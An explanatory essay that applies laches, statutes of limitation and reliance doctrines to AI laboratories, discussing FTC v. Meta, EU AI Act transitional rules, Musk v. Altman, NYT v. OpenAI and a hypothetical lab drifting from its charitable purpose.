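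The states replied that they could still challenge Facebook's conduct because it was ongoing, but the judges disagreed. The FTC was seeking much the same remedy in a separate case, but that didn't help the states, because the FTC might lose and a second lawsuit would add to Facebook's risk.

The ruling is persuasive about the delay but less so about the harm. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that a complaint seldom contains enough undisputed facts to establish laches. It still upheld the dismissal before either side had presented evidence at trial, and it did not estimate the cost of separating the companies. Eight years of integration must have made separation harder, but Facebook never had to show by how much. No court decided in this case whether the purchases were lawful. *Old, Not Odd*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the decision exposed the limits of the states' power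 to enforce antitrust law.

### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC sued on the same day as the states and also wanted to undo the purchases, but its case lasted longer. Boasberg dismissed the first version in 2021, allowed an amended one to proceed in 2022, and held a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

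According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the FTC's difficulty was the wording of the statute that lets it seek an injunction, rather than laches. The statute applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg concluded that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial. The FTC argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that such a law might be sensible but that Congress had not passed it.

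By 2025 the market had changed a lot. Americans were spending only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching strangers' videos that an algorithm had recommended, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", in which people share things with friends and family, and that its only competitors there were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. When Boasberg also counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent in the market. When he added only TikTok, Meta had at most 54 per cent, which he still thought was too little for a monopoly.

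TikTok had arrived in the United States only in 2018, and Boasberg remarked that his own opinions of 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned it. Delay therefore hurt the FTC differently from the states, which lost because Facebook had become harder to break up. The FTC lost because, in the judge's view, the monopoly it wanted to end no longer existed. If he was right about the market, the result is defensible, since breaking up a company is a drastic remedy for a problem that no longer exists. But the ruling also means that nobody decided whether Meta had a monopoly when it made the purchases.

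The FTC might have lost even if it had sued in 2014. Boasberg doubted its definition of the market from the start, and whenever it sued, the FTC would have found it awkward to explain why it had let both purchases go ahead. Almost five years of the delay came after it sued, so a challenger can lose years even after going to court.

The FTC has appealed, a decision reported on 20 January in Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In May it told the appeals court that Boasberg should have examined the market as it stood when the FTC sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The FTC said in its brief that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision (quoted in MLex, 2026, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*). More than two dozen state attorneys general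 supported the appeal, Perlman (2026) reported on 1 June in *States Back FTC's DC Circ. Appeal In Meta Monopoly Case*.

In its August response, Meta stressed how little of what people see on its apps now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The court had not yet scheduled a hearing when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC was still arguing for a reversal on 6 October, and there is no report of a ruling since. Even if the FTC wins on timing, it would still have to prove that Meta had a monopoly in December 2020, when TikTok was already popular.

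### How the EU AI Act treats systems already in use

Legislators can also protect existing arrangements directly, without asking whether anyone delayed. The European Union's AI Act does this in Article 111, which deals with AI that is already on the market when new rules start to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article in July 2026. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text:

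| What is already on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
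| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

Most of these rules give providers extra time, but the rule for high-risk systems in private use has no final deadline. According to the regulation's preamble, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. The exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans outright.

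The amendment also increased the number of systems that will qualify. *Article 111, EU AI Act* reproduces the earlier version, which set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems. The EU postponed it by 16 months for some systems and two years for others because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That concern was reasonable, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist yet. But every high-risk system that reaches the market during the extra time can also keep its protection until someone redesigns it.

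This gives companies a reason to launch before the cut-off and then leave the design alone. A provider that finds a safer design might hesitate to adopt it if the change is significant enough to trigger all the other requirements. A fixed deadline, like the one for public authorities, avoids that problem because the provider will have to comply whether or not it changes the design.

### Honest reliance and reliance built on purpose

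The best reason to protect reliance is that many of the people who relied did nothing wrong. The engineer who took shares and the clinic that built on the laboratory's model could not have known that a donor was unhappy, while the donor could have warned everyone with one email. Protection also makes it possible to plan. Lenders who thought a court might undo a restructuring ten years later would charge more for a loan or refuse to make one. Facebook itself could fairly claim to have relied honestly, at least in the Instagram deal, because the FTC had reviewed the deal and taken no action.

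The same protection also rewards a company for making its decisions hard to undo. A company that expects a challenge can merge its databases, sign exclusive contracts and hand out shares as fast as possible, then point to the damage a reversal would cause. Antitrust lawyers call this scrambling the eggs. No court has found that Facebook combined its services to defeat a later lawsuit, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to integrate what they buy. But the judges in the states' case counted the integration in Facebook's favour without asking why it had taken place, so the tactic could work.

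In older law, Lord Cranworth would not protect a builder who knew the land belonged to someone else. By the same reasoning, a company deserves little protection for commitments it made after hearing an objection, or while hiding the facts that would have prompted one. OpenAI finished its restructuring after Musk had sued, so by then it could hardly have been relying on his silence, although it could argue that no court had ordered it to stop.

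Motives are difficult to prove, so it may be more useful to ask whether a company could have made its decision easier to reverse. The laboratory could have offered its investors a contract that let the non-profit take back control on agreed terms. If it chose an irreversible contract without a good commercial reason, its complaints about the cost of reversal should carry less weight.

A court or board can also spare people who had no part in the decision. For example, it could restore the non-profit's control over the company without changing the engineers' shares or the clinic's contract. That might achieve only half as much as a full reversal, but it could cost far less. In the worked example, a correction worth 5 that cost 2 would bring an expected gain of 2.75 in the fifth year, while a full reversal would bring an expected loss of 6.5.

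## Why the law limits the time for bringing claims

Honest reliance is only one reason for cutting off old claims. Lawmakers have limited the time for bringing claims since at least 424, when a Roman law put a time limit on every kind of lawsuit. Some limits were generous. Until 1540, an English claimant to land could rely on events as far back as the coronation of Richard I in 1189. An English Act of 1623 set a fixed number of years for bringing most kinds of lawsuit, and American legislators modeled their own laws on it.

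The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), asked what could justify taking away someone's rights, "a pure evil as far as it goes", because time has passed. Ochoa and Wistrich (1997), in *The Puzzling Purposes of Statutes of Limitation*, collected the answers that courts and scholars had given and found weaknesses in nearly all of them, but still thought time limits were worth having. Most of these answers depend on assumptions about what happens while a claimant waits, and those assumptions do not always hold in an AI laboratory.

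### Evidence fades, but unevenly

The loss of evidence, which also matters under laches, is one of the most common reasons judges give for fixed time limits, but delay does not affect all evidence in the same way. Ochoa and Wistrich cite estimates that people recall about 60 per cent of what they learn after twenty minutes, under 40 per cent after nine hours and about 25 per cent after a month. After that they forget slowly, so a witness may remember little more after one year than after four. These figures resemble those that Hermann Ebbinghaus got in the 1880s by memorising nonsense syllables, so they are a rough guide at best to how well people remember a boardroom dispute. Some evidence improves with time. As more people fall ill, it becomes clearer whether a chemical causes a disease, although it also becomes harder to prove who was exposed to it. Fixed time limits also bar claims by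 people who have kept all their documents.

AI laboratories keep unusually good records of some things. Engineers store code in systems that log who changed each line and when, and a laboratory can also keep its test results and old versions of its models. If it does, an investigator could find out eight years later which safety tests a model had failed and who released it anyway. Fading evidence is therefore a weaker reason for a short deadline in AI cases than in car accident cases.

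However, logs seldom show why people acted or what they understood at the time. In *Musk v. Altman*, emails and private notes from 2017 survived, but the jurors still had to decide what Musk knew or should have known by August 2021. The laboratory also owns the logs and can delete them. Ochoa and Wistrich see an advantage in fixed time limits because companies know when they can safely destroy old records. For an AI project this is a drawback, because a short deadline is supposed to be justified by the loss of evidence over time, but it could itself cause that loss.

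### Repose for people and for those who deal with them

Repose partly means peace of mind. Most people think that someone who made a mistake should not have to fear a lawsuit for the rest of their life. Ochoa and Wistrich add that the worst wrongdoers probably worry least, so a long limitation period most troubles people who did little or nothing wrong. When the potential defendant is a company, the peace of mind at stake is that of its managers and employees.

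Holmes thought lawyers should look at the person who gains from the passage of time rather than the one who loses. He wrote that something you have long enjoyed as your own "takes root in your being and cannot be torn away" without your resenting it, however you came by it. This describes people well, but it is as true of a thief as of an honest buyer, so it explains why people fight to keep things better than it explains why the law should let them.

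The case for protecting third parties is stronger. Someone who buys a house needs to know that nobody will turn up with a fifty-year-old claim to the land. Ochoa and Wistrich also imagine a company whose drug turns out, after twenty years, to have harmful side effects. The victims deserve compensation, but paying it would bankrupt the company, which by then may have thousands of investors, hundreds of employees and dozens of lenders. Long-lasting risks are also expensive to insure. In about a tenth of reported product liability cases, the injury came more than ten years after the sale.

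All of this also applies to an AI company facing claims for money. If it had to pay billions over a reorganisation ten years earlier, employees who joined long afterwards would be among those who suffered.

The argument for repose doesn't carry over to a danger that still exists. Suppose a laboratory released a model in 2023 with a flaw that lets users obtain instructions for making a poison. By 2033 it may be fair to spare the engineer who approved the release from a lawsuit. But if the model is still in use, someone could obtain the instructions tomorrow, and the person they poison will have had no earlier chance to complain. Courts have sometimes made a similar distinction. Ochoa and Wistrich cite a 1979 case, *Wyatt v. Union Mortgage Co.*, in which the California Supreme Court held that the defendants had no right to repose because their conduct was continuing.

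### Diligence depends on what people can see

Judges often say that equity helps the vigilant and not those who sleep on their rights. Critics reply that laziness is an odd reason to lose a good claim. One scholar imagined a defendant who admits breaking a contract but argues that the claimant should get nothing because she was "a lazy slob". A time bar is also a clumsy punishment, since the wrongdoer keeps the money. Ochoa and Wistrich point out that it would be more efficient to make the wrongdoer pay and then confiscate part of the award.

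A better argument is that a claimant who knows about a dispute can quietly collect evidence while an unsuspecting defendant throws it away. Ochoa and Wistrich show that this depends on who knows about the possible claim:

| Who knows | What delay does | Example in an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claimant | The defendant loses evidence that the claimant can save | A former employee keeps notes of a broken promise that managers have forgotten |
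| Both sides | Both can save evidence, and either can go to court | A donor complains in writing and the laboratory rejects the complaint |
| Neither side | Both lose evidence, which usually hurts the claimant more because the claimant has to prove the case | Nobody has noticed that a model was trained on data the charity had promised not to use |
| Only the defendant | The defendant can save helpful evidence and hope that time runs out | A laboratory moves its best models into a subsidiary without telling its donors |

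The case for a deadline is strongest when only the claimant knows the relevant facts. Outsiders to an AI project are usually closer to the opposite position, where only the defendant knows them and the case for a deadline is weakest. A donor may see an annual report and a few public announcements, and a member of the public may see only the product. They can ask questions, but the laboratory decides how fully to answer.

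It is fair to expect more of a director who receives the board papers, or of a founder who received a term sheet and could afford a lawyer to read it. It is harder to say how much to expect of employees, who often see a great deal but may have promised to keep it confidential. A laboratory that wants to hold people to a deadline should first have told them, in terms they could understand, what it was doing.

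### New standards and the need for an end

People usually find it unfair to judge old conduct by standards that nobody held at the time. Ochoa and Wistrich found no California court that gave this as a reason for time limits, and they note that standards sometimes loosen, so a defendant can benefit from being sued late. But the concern is serious in AI, where researchers devise new safety tests every few months. It would be wrong to fine a laboratory for failing in 2023 to run a test that nobody invented until 2026, but reasonable to make it run that test now if people still use the model.

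Disputes also have to end at some point. Chief Justice John Marshall thought that claims with no time limit would be "utterly repugnant to the genius of our laws". Courts have limited capacity, and old cases take time away from new ones.

Time limits are not a very good way to save courts work, though, because the parties then argue about whether the claim is late. Almost 15 per cent of published opinions in civil appeals deal with time limits in some way, according to a California practice guide quoted in Wistrich's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Statutes of Limitation*. Legislators can also use a short deadline to get rid of claims they dislike without saying so. In 1905 California cut the period for personal injury and wrongful death claims from two years to one. Ochoa and Wistrich think the likely reason was that industrial machinery had led to many more such claims.

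### What time bars cost

The most obvious objection to time limits is that they defeat valid claims. This is deliberate, since a rule that stopped only bad claims would add little to a court's ordinary power to reject them. When a good claim fails, the victim gets nothing and the wrongdoer keeps the gain. Potential wrongdoers may also become less careful. In the economic model in *Statutes of limitations for accident cases* (2000), a shorter period weakens the incentive to take care but also prevents some of the costly litigation that comes from legal error.

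Another drawback is that a defendant who knows about a wrong has a reason to keep quiet until the deadline passes. Ohio State's *Statutes of Limitations*, a page defending time limits for sex discrimination claims, argues that prompt claims give institutions the information they need to protect others. That argument is sensible when the institution does not already have the information. But the university was facing lawsuits over Richard Strauss, a doctor who had worked there for two decades. In 2019, investigators hired by the university reported that he had abused at least 177 students and that staff had known of complaints as early as 1979.

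Time bars also do the most harm to people who learn the relevant facts late. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, called its law on time limits unfair, complex, uncertain and outdated. The Commission's *Limitation of Actions* (2001) describes how a woman whose father had sexually abused her might have longer to sue her mother for carelessly failing to stop him than to sue the father himself, because the law allowed for late knowledge in negligence claims but not in claims for deliberate injury. Adjin-Tettey and Kodar (2010), in *Improving the Potential of Tort Law for Redressing Historical Abuse Claims*, ask whether Canadian courts should also consider the imbalance of power between the two sides.

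The Law Commission accepted that any time limit could be seen as "rough justice" for claimants, but it did not want to abolish time limits. For most claims it recommended three years from when the claimant knew, or should have known, the important facts, and a final limit of ten years whatever the claimant knew. The final limit would not run if the defendant had dishonestly hidden the facts, and would not apply to personal injuries. The government accepted the proposals in principle in 2002 and dropped them in November 2009, according to the Law Commission. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Commercial Court Seminar 2024 Limitation* (2024), a speaker who had once hoped for the reforms said that their failure did not surprise private lawyers.

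The proposals were a fair compromise for ordinary lawsuits, but they would not have helped everyone who was not told the relevant facts. If a laboratory honestly saw no need to tell its donors about a change, and the donors found out in the eleventh year, they would be too late to sue.

### Reducing a late claim instead of ending it

Under most time limits, a claim keeps its full value for perhaps four years and then loses all of it at once, although the harm from delay builds up gradually. Ehud Guttel and M. Novick proposed in *A New Approach to Old Cases* (2004) that a late claim should survive but be worth less. The reduction would depend on how much the loss of evidence had improved the claimant's chances.

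Suppose someone claims $1 million and would have had a 30 per cent chance of winning if they had sued promptly. They wait until the defendant's best witness has died, and their chance rises to 60 per cent. The court would multiply the damages by the old chance divided by the new one:

$1 million × (0.30 ÷ 0.60) = $500,000

The claim was worth $300,000 on average before the delay (30 per cent of $1 million) and is worth the same afterwards (60 per cent of $500,000), so the death of the witness leaves both parties no better or worse off on average.

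Wistrich admires the idea but has several objections. It assumes that delay hurts only the defendant, when claimants lose evidence too. It offers no repose, because no claim ever expires. Parties would struggle to predict the discount, which would make settlement harder, and a vague future penalty would do little to hurry a claimant who tends to procrastinate. His most damaging objection is that judges cannot easily value evidence that no longer exists. To arrive at 30 per cent, the court would have to know roughly what the dead witness would have said.

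His own scheme is cruder and easier to use. In his example, a claimant who sues within a year can recover everything, which drops to 75 per cent in the second year, 50 per cent in the third, 25 per cent in the fourth, and nothing after that. He relies partly on an experiment in which 60 students proofread three texts. Those who had to hand in one text a week found more mistakes and had fewer delays than those with a single deadline at the end.

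He admits that the scheme works less well when the claimant wants an order about future conduct instead of money. If a publisher were illegally selling 100,000 copies of a book each year, and the author sued in the second year, he suggests that the court could let the publisher go on selling 25,000. This is awkward for books and would be worse for an AI laboratory, because nobody would want it to run only three-quarters of a safety test when an objection came late. If a charity had lost all its votes in a company, giving back 75 per cent would normally restore full control and giving back 25 per cent would restore hardly any, so the sudden drop in what the claimant recovers would return at about half.

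Graduated limits are therefore most useful when the claim is for money. But an oversight body could borrow the idea that people who object late should get less than people who object promptly. For example, a late objector might get a change in what the laboratory does next but no payment for what it has already done.

### Past liability and future correction

That example depends on the difference between two things a deadline might cut off. One is a claim about past conduct, in which someone seeks damages, the return of profits or a penalty. The other is the power to change what a project does from now on, for instance by requiring a new test, withdrawing a model or making the laboratory publish its research again.

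Claims over past faults and decisions about what should happen next should have different deadlines. Even if a statute of repose stops the owner of a cracked wall from suing the builder, a city inspector can still order the owner to repair it so that it doesn't fall on people in the street, whoever was to blame for the crack. The Law Commission similarly left family proceedings out of its scheme because it thought a time limit would be inappropriate for, say, an application about the care of children after a divorce. A court deciding where a child should live has to consider the child's future needs, however long ago the parents separated.

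The reasons for time limits mostly support this distinction. An inspector can find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it today, without relying on anyone's memory of events in 2023. Applying current standards to future conduct is not retrospective. An order that blames nobody also disturbs people's peace of mind much less.

In a doubtful case, it helps to ask whether the order would make sense even if everyone had behaved properly. An order to adopt a new safety test would, but an order to repay the profits of 2019 would not. Musk's request that the court remove Altman from OpenAI's board could be classified either way. As a punishment for alleged deception years ago, it belongs with past liability, but a board that no longer trusted its chief executive could dismiss him without proving that he had done anything unlawful. The verdict that Musk sued too late doesn't prevent OpenAI's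 directors from choosing to publish more of its research next year.

### When future correction also harms people who relied

One objection is that requiring a change in future conduct can ruin someone as surely as a claim for damages. If a clinic has built its appointment system on a laboratory's model, an order to withdraw the model does the clinic the same harm whether the order counts as punishment or correction.

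Courts do not always distinguish between claims that seek to change the future and claims about the past. The states that sued to break up Facebook wanted to change the future, but their claims still failed because of laches. The Law Commission also wanted courts to remain free to refuse equitable remedies because of delay, even before the fixed period had expired.

The objection is strong, but it mostly concerns how to make a change rather than whether anyone should have the power to make it. The clinic could probably cope with losing the model if it had a year to find another supplier. An oversight body can give notice, exempt existing users for a time or compensate people who relied honestly. If the danger is too urgent for notice, compensation matters more. People also have less reason to complain if they knew from the start that the rules might change, although investors who know this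 will want better terms, and some will not invest.

The distinction between past and future is weaker for ownership. Suppose an engineer has accepted shares in place of salary for five years, and a regulator then cancels the shares in a restructuring. The order formally applies to the future, but it takes away pay for work already done. The right to challenge who owns a laboratory should therefore expire much sooner than the power to change how it tests, releases or publishes its models.

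There is also a risk of abuse. A board that has missed the deadline for penalising an executive could close her department instead and call it a correction. And since almost every old decision has some effect today, a challenger could describe almost any old grievance as a continuing one. To reopen a matter after the deadline, an oversight body should have to point to something the project is still doing, or a risk that still exists, and explain why it would want the change no matter who had made the original decision.

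## When the clock starts and what can stop it

Two judges can apply the same limitation period to the same facts and reach opposite results if they start the period at different times. Jamshid Aryeh, who ran a copy shop in California, leased two copiers from Canon and paid extra for copies above a monthly allowance. He alleged that Canon's technicians ran at least 5,028 test copies over 17 service visits between February 2002 and November 2004, and that Canon charged him for them. He sued in January 2008 under a law with a four-year limit. The trial judge started the period at the first alleged overcharge, in 2002, and dismissed the whole case. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the Supreme Court of California revived part of the case by giving each monthly bill its own four-year period. The court also listed most of the rules that can delay or pause a limitation period.

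### Accrual, discovery and inquiry notice

A claim normally accrues when it is complete, which in California means that someone has done wrong and the wrong has caused harm. The limitations period then starts to run, even if the claimant does not know about the wrong. If a laboratory spends a restricted donation on something else in March and the donor finds out in November, eight months of the period have already passed.

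The discovery rule delays the start of the limitations period until the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to discover it. The California Supreme Court called it the most important of the exceptions, and Musk relied on it when he said he had learned the truth only in 2023.

Lawyers call having "reason to discover" a claim inquiry notice, and it can come long before the claimant is certain. In the January 2026 order reproduced by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers took her test for fraud from *Hamilton Materials v. Dow Chemical* (2007), a federal appeals court decision. Under that test, claimants are on notice once they learn, or receive enough warning, that a statement was false.

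The rule can be harsh. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman suspected by 1978 that a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy had injured her. She could not find out which company had made it, so she would probably have lost if she had sued then. She sued in 1981, after a new ruling allowed victims to sue without that proof. California's highest court held that she was too late, because her one-year period had started when she suspected wrongdoing.

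### A new wrong each time, or one long wrong

Paula Petrella inherited the right to renew the copyright in a 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta, and she said that MGM's film *Raging Bull* (1980) was based on it. She renewed the copyright in 1991, her lawyer warned MGM in 1998, and she sued in January 2009. Ginsburg (2014), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer*, explained that each new copy or sale is a separate wrong with its own three-year period for suing. Petrella could therefore sue over what MGM had done since January 2006, but MGM kept what it had earned before then. If a single three-year period had started with MGM's first infringement, she would have been too late to sue at all.

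On the same principle, Aryeh could claim only for charges since January 2004, roughly the last ten months of an alleged practice that lasted almost three years. The judges gave a good reason for allowing even these claims. If the first overcharge had started the only clock, Canon could have kept overcharging him forever once four years had passed.

A new clock starts only if there is a new wrong, and people can disagree about whether there has been one. Canon argued that Aryeh was complaining about a single deception, which took place when he signed the leases. The judges said they might have agreed if he had alleged only that. An AI laboratory could make a similar argument if it moved its models into a subsidiary once and then collected profits from them for ten years. A donor would answer that each year's profits were a fresh misuse of charitable property. Much would depend on what the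 laboratory had promised, because a promise not to transfer the models can be broken only once, while a duty to use them for charity could be broken every year.

Judges sometimes treat a series of acts as one continuing wrong, so that the limitation period starts with the last act and the claimant can recover for all of them. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that some injuries consist of many small harms, any one of which might not justify a claim, and that making people sue over every slight is unwise.

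That comes close to describing drift. But Aryeh could not use the doctrine, because he had recognised the overcharges as wrong from 2002 and kept records of them. An early stakeholder who logs each departure from a project's purpose could therefore have a weaker argument than one who noticed the pattern late.

European judges have been more generous to victims of anticompetitive conduct. Heureka, a Czech price-comparison site, sued Google in June 2020 for favouring its own comparison service in search results. Under the Czech rules, a separate three-year limitation period started for each part of the harm once Heureka knew, or should have known, about that part and who was responsible. LexBlog reports that this would have defeated Heureka's claims for February 2013 to June 2016. In *Heureka Group a.s. v Google LLC* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law did not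 allow such a rule.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Infringements of EU competition law* (2024), a press release on the case, the period cannot start until the infringement has ended and the victim knows the conduct was an infringement. Victims generally learn this when the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, publishes a summary of its decision. It must also be possible to pause the period while the Commission investigates, because outsiders can seldom prove such an infringement without an official finding. In *Nissan Iberia (C-21/24)*, Ben Moussa (2025) describes a later ruling that also deferred the start for claims based on national authorities' decisions.

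Separate clocks left Petrella and Aryeh with some claims when they would otherwise have had none, but would have cost Heureka several years of damages. The European rule also has a drawback, because a company that never stops the conduct can never be sure that old claims have expired. The rule applies only to competition law, so a donor who accuses a charity of abandoning its purpose could not rely on it.

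### Pauses and final cut-offs

California courts can pause the limitations period if a defendant's deception causes a plaintiff to sue too late. The court in Aryeh's case cited *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court* (1999) for this rule, called fraudulent concealment. Silence is not usually enough unless the defendant had a duty to speak. A laboratory that leaves a transfer out of its newsletter may not have concealed it in this sense, but the discovery rule might still help a donor who had no other way to find out.

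Judges may also pause the period for someone who reasonably and in good faith tries another remedy first, if the defendant had fair warning of the claim. A donor who starts with the laboratory's own complaints procedure might get this pause, but won't know until a judge rules, possibly years later.

A tolling agreement is safer because both sides sign it beforehand. Under section 360.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a defendant can waive the time limit in a signed document. A waiver signed before the period expires can add up to four years, and the defendant can renew it. A laboratory might sign to avoid a lawsuit today, and a worried founder would gain time to see what the laboratory did next.

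All of this may be no help against a statute of repose, which sets a final cut-off for claims. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), landowners in North Carolina learned in 2009 that chemicals had contaminated their well water, and they blamed an electronics company that had sold its plant there in 1987. State law barred such claims ten years after the defendant's last act, so theirs had expired about twelve years before they learned of the contamination. A federal law delays ordinary limitation periods until people discover the pollution, but the US Supreme Court held that it does not affect statutes of repose.

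### Four steps and one late claim

The choice of rule can decide everything in a case of drift. An invented non-profit laboratory takes four steps:

- In year 0 it announces a for-profit subsidiary.
- In year 2 it secretly moves its best models into the subsidiary, which a donor discovers in year 5.
- In year 4 it announces that it will stop publishing its research.
- In year 6 it publicly sells another company exclusive rights to its models.

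The donor sues in year 7.5. The limitation period is three years, and for simplicity each step counts as a wrong. The table gives the year in which the period ends for each step. A claim is open if that year is later than 7.5.

| Rule | Subsidiary (year 0) | Secret transfer (year 2) | End of publishing (year 4) | Exclusive sale (year 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clock from the first step | 3, barred | 3, barred | 3, barred | 3, barred |
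| A separate clock for each step | 3, barred | 5, barred | 7, barred | 9, open |
| Separate clocks and discovery | 3, barred | 8, open | 7, barred | 9, open |
| One continuing wrong | 9, open | 9, open | 9, open | 9, open |
| Separate clocks, discovery and a final cut-off five years after each step | 3, barred | 7, barred | 7, barred | 9, open |

If a single clock covers every step, the donor's right to challenge the exclusive sale expires three years before the sale takes place. That result is indefensible if the sale was itself a wrong. Treating the steps as one continuing wrong has the opposite problem, because it lets the donor challenge a subsidiary that the laboratory announced more than seven years earlier and that employees and investors have relied on since.

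Separate clocks with a discovery rule avoid both extremes but, oddly, can bar a challenge to a later act before an earlier one. The donor can challenge the secret transfer of year 2 but not the later decision to stop publishing, because the laboratory announced that decision. This seems fair, since it rewards the laboratory for telling people what it is doing.

The result also depends heavily on small facts. If the laboratory's accounts for year 4 would have led a reasonable donor to ask about the models, the clock for the transfer starts in year 4 and runs out in year 7, half a year before the lawsuit. If the two sides had signed a tolling agreement in year 6.5, the donor could still challenge the end of publishing. The five-year cut-off leaves the donor two years to sue after discovering the transfer, instead of three.

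### Why a harmless first step can be costly

The example favors the donor more than real drift would, because it assumes that every step was wrongful. A laboratory that sets up a subsidiary to raise money may not have broken any promise, and a donor who sued at once could lose because no harm had occurred yet. But the donor learns from the announcement of the subsidiary that the laboratory is willing to take private investment. If the models later end up in the subsidiary, a judge could decide that a reasonable donor would have asked about them at the start.

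How the claimant describes the drift also matters. A donor who presents four steps as parts of one scheme makes them look more serious, but also invites the laboratory to argue that the clock started at the first visible step. Presenting the steps separately gives a claim about the latest one the best chance of being in time, but makes each step look smaller and easier to excuse.

Musk faced this difficulty when he argued that OpenAI had changed gradually. He sued about a year and a half after the $10 billion Microsoft deal of January 2023, so a claim about that deal alone would have been in time if the deal counted as a new wrong with its own clock. He would then have had to show that the deal itself broke a promise, rather than just continued a change he already knew about.

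### What The New York Times should have known

A dispute between newspapers and OpenAI depends on how much a claimant should infer from public information. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train language models. Copyright owners have three years to sue, so OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss the claims about copying in 2019 and 2020 for two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

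Of OpenAI's evidence, the most awkward for The Times was the newspaper's own article about GPT-3, published on 24 November 2020, 33 days before the cut-off date. In it, the reporter Cade Metz wrote that the model had learned by analysing nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media "and the rest of the internet". OpenAI also pointed to a Microsoft web page from May 2020 about models that learned from billions of pages of public documents.

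On 4 April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York let the claims continue. OpenAI had to prove that The Times knew or should have known of the copying by 27 December 2020, and he did not think the articles it cited were enough. Copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and Metz had written about the internet as a whole without reporting that OpenAI copied The Times's own work. Stein added that OpenAI became a household name only with ChatGPT, two years later. He reached the same conclusion about eight local newspapers that had sued in April 2024.

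OpenAI argued that a sophisticated publisher like The New York Times should have acted promptly, but the federal appeals court for New York had already refused to apply a stricter rule to sophisticated copyright owners. Vice Chancellor Glasscock was stricter with Lehman Brothers and T. Rowe Price, but they could see that their dividends had stopped, whereas the Times could not look inside OpenAI's training data.

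Stein's decision was reasonable at such an early stage, when he had to assume that the newspapers' allegations were true and could dismiss the claims only if they were clearly late. It is less clear that The Times would win on this point at trial. It had millions of articles online, and its own reporter had written that a model learned from the rest of the internet, so it might have been expected to wonder whether its website was included. Stein left that question open, writing that later evidence might show that the newspapers had known in time to sue.

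Justice Ginsburg had described copyright damages as covering only the previous three years, but in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that an owner whose claim is timely under the discovery rule can recover for older infringements too. If the newspapers discovered the copying late enough, they can seek damages for 2019 and 2020, which could be worth a lot of money.

The two sides have since moved on to other arguments. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers parts of Brockman's journal and 88 million records of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations asked Stein on 4 September to decide central questions without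 a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes the dispute as mainly about whether copyright law allows companies to train models on published articles, and whether the models' answers replace the originals.

The news organisations then urged Stein not to rule that such training is fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without permission (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). As of 2 November, he had still not ruled, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). None of these reports mentions a new decision on timing.

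### Suing too soon and waiting to see

If the clock starts early, people feel pressure to sue before they know whether they have a serious complaint. Ginsburg thought a rule of "sue soon, or forever hold your peace" would force copyright owners to fight infringements that seemed harmless, in case they grew. The same pressure on an AI charity's donors could do more damage. The charity would have to spend donations on lawyers to defend decisions that might prove sensible, and a lawsuit from a founder could frighten away other funders.

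When the clock starts late, claimants can wait to see whether a venture succeeds. MGM accused Petrella of this, and she had admitted delaying because the film was deep in debt and would probably never recoup its costs. The dissenting justices criticized such waiting. Ginsburg saw nothing improper in it, because an owner who waits loses the right to older profits, and an infringement may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

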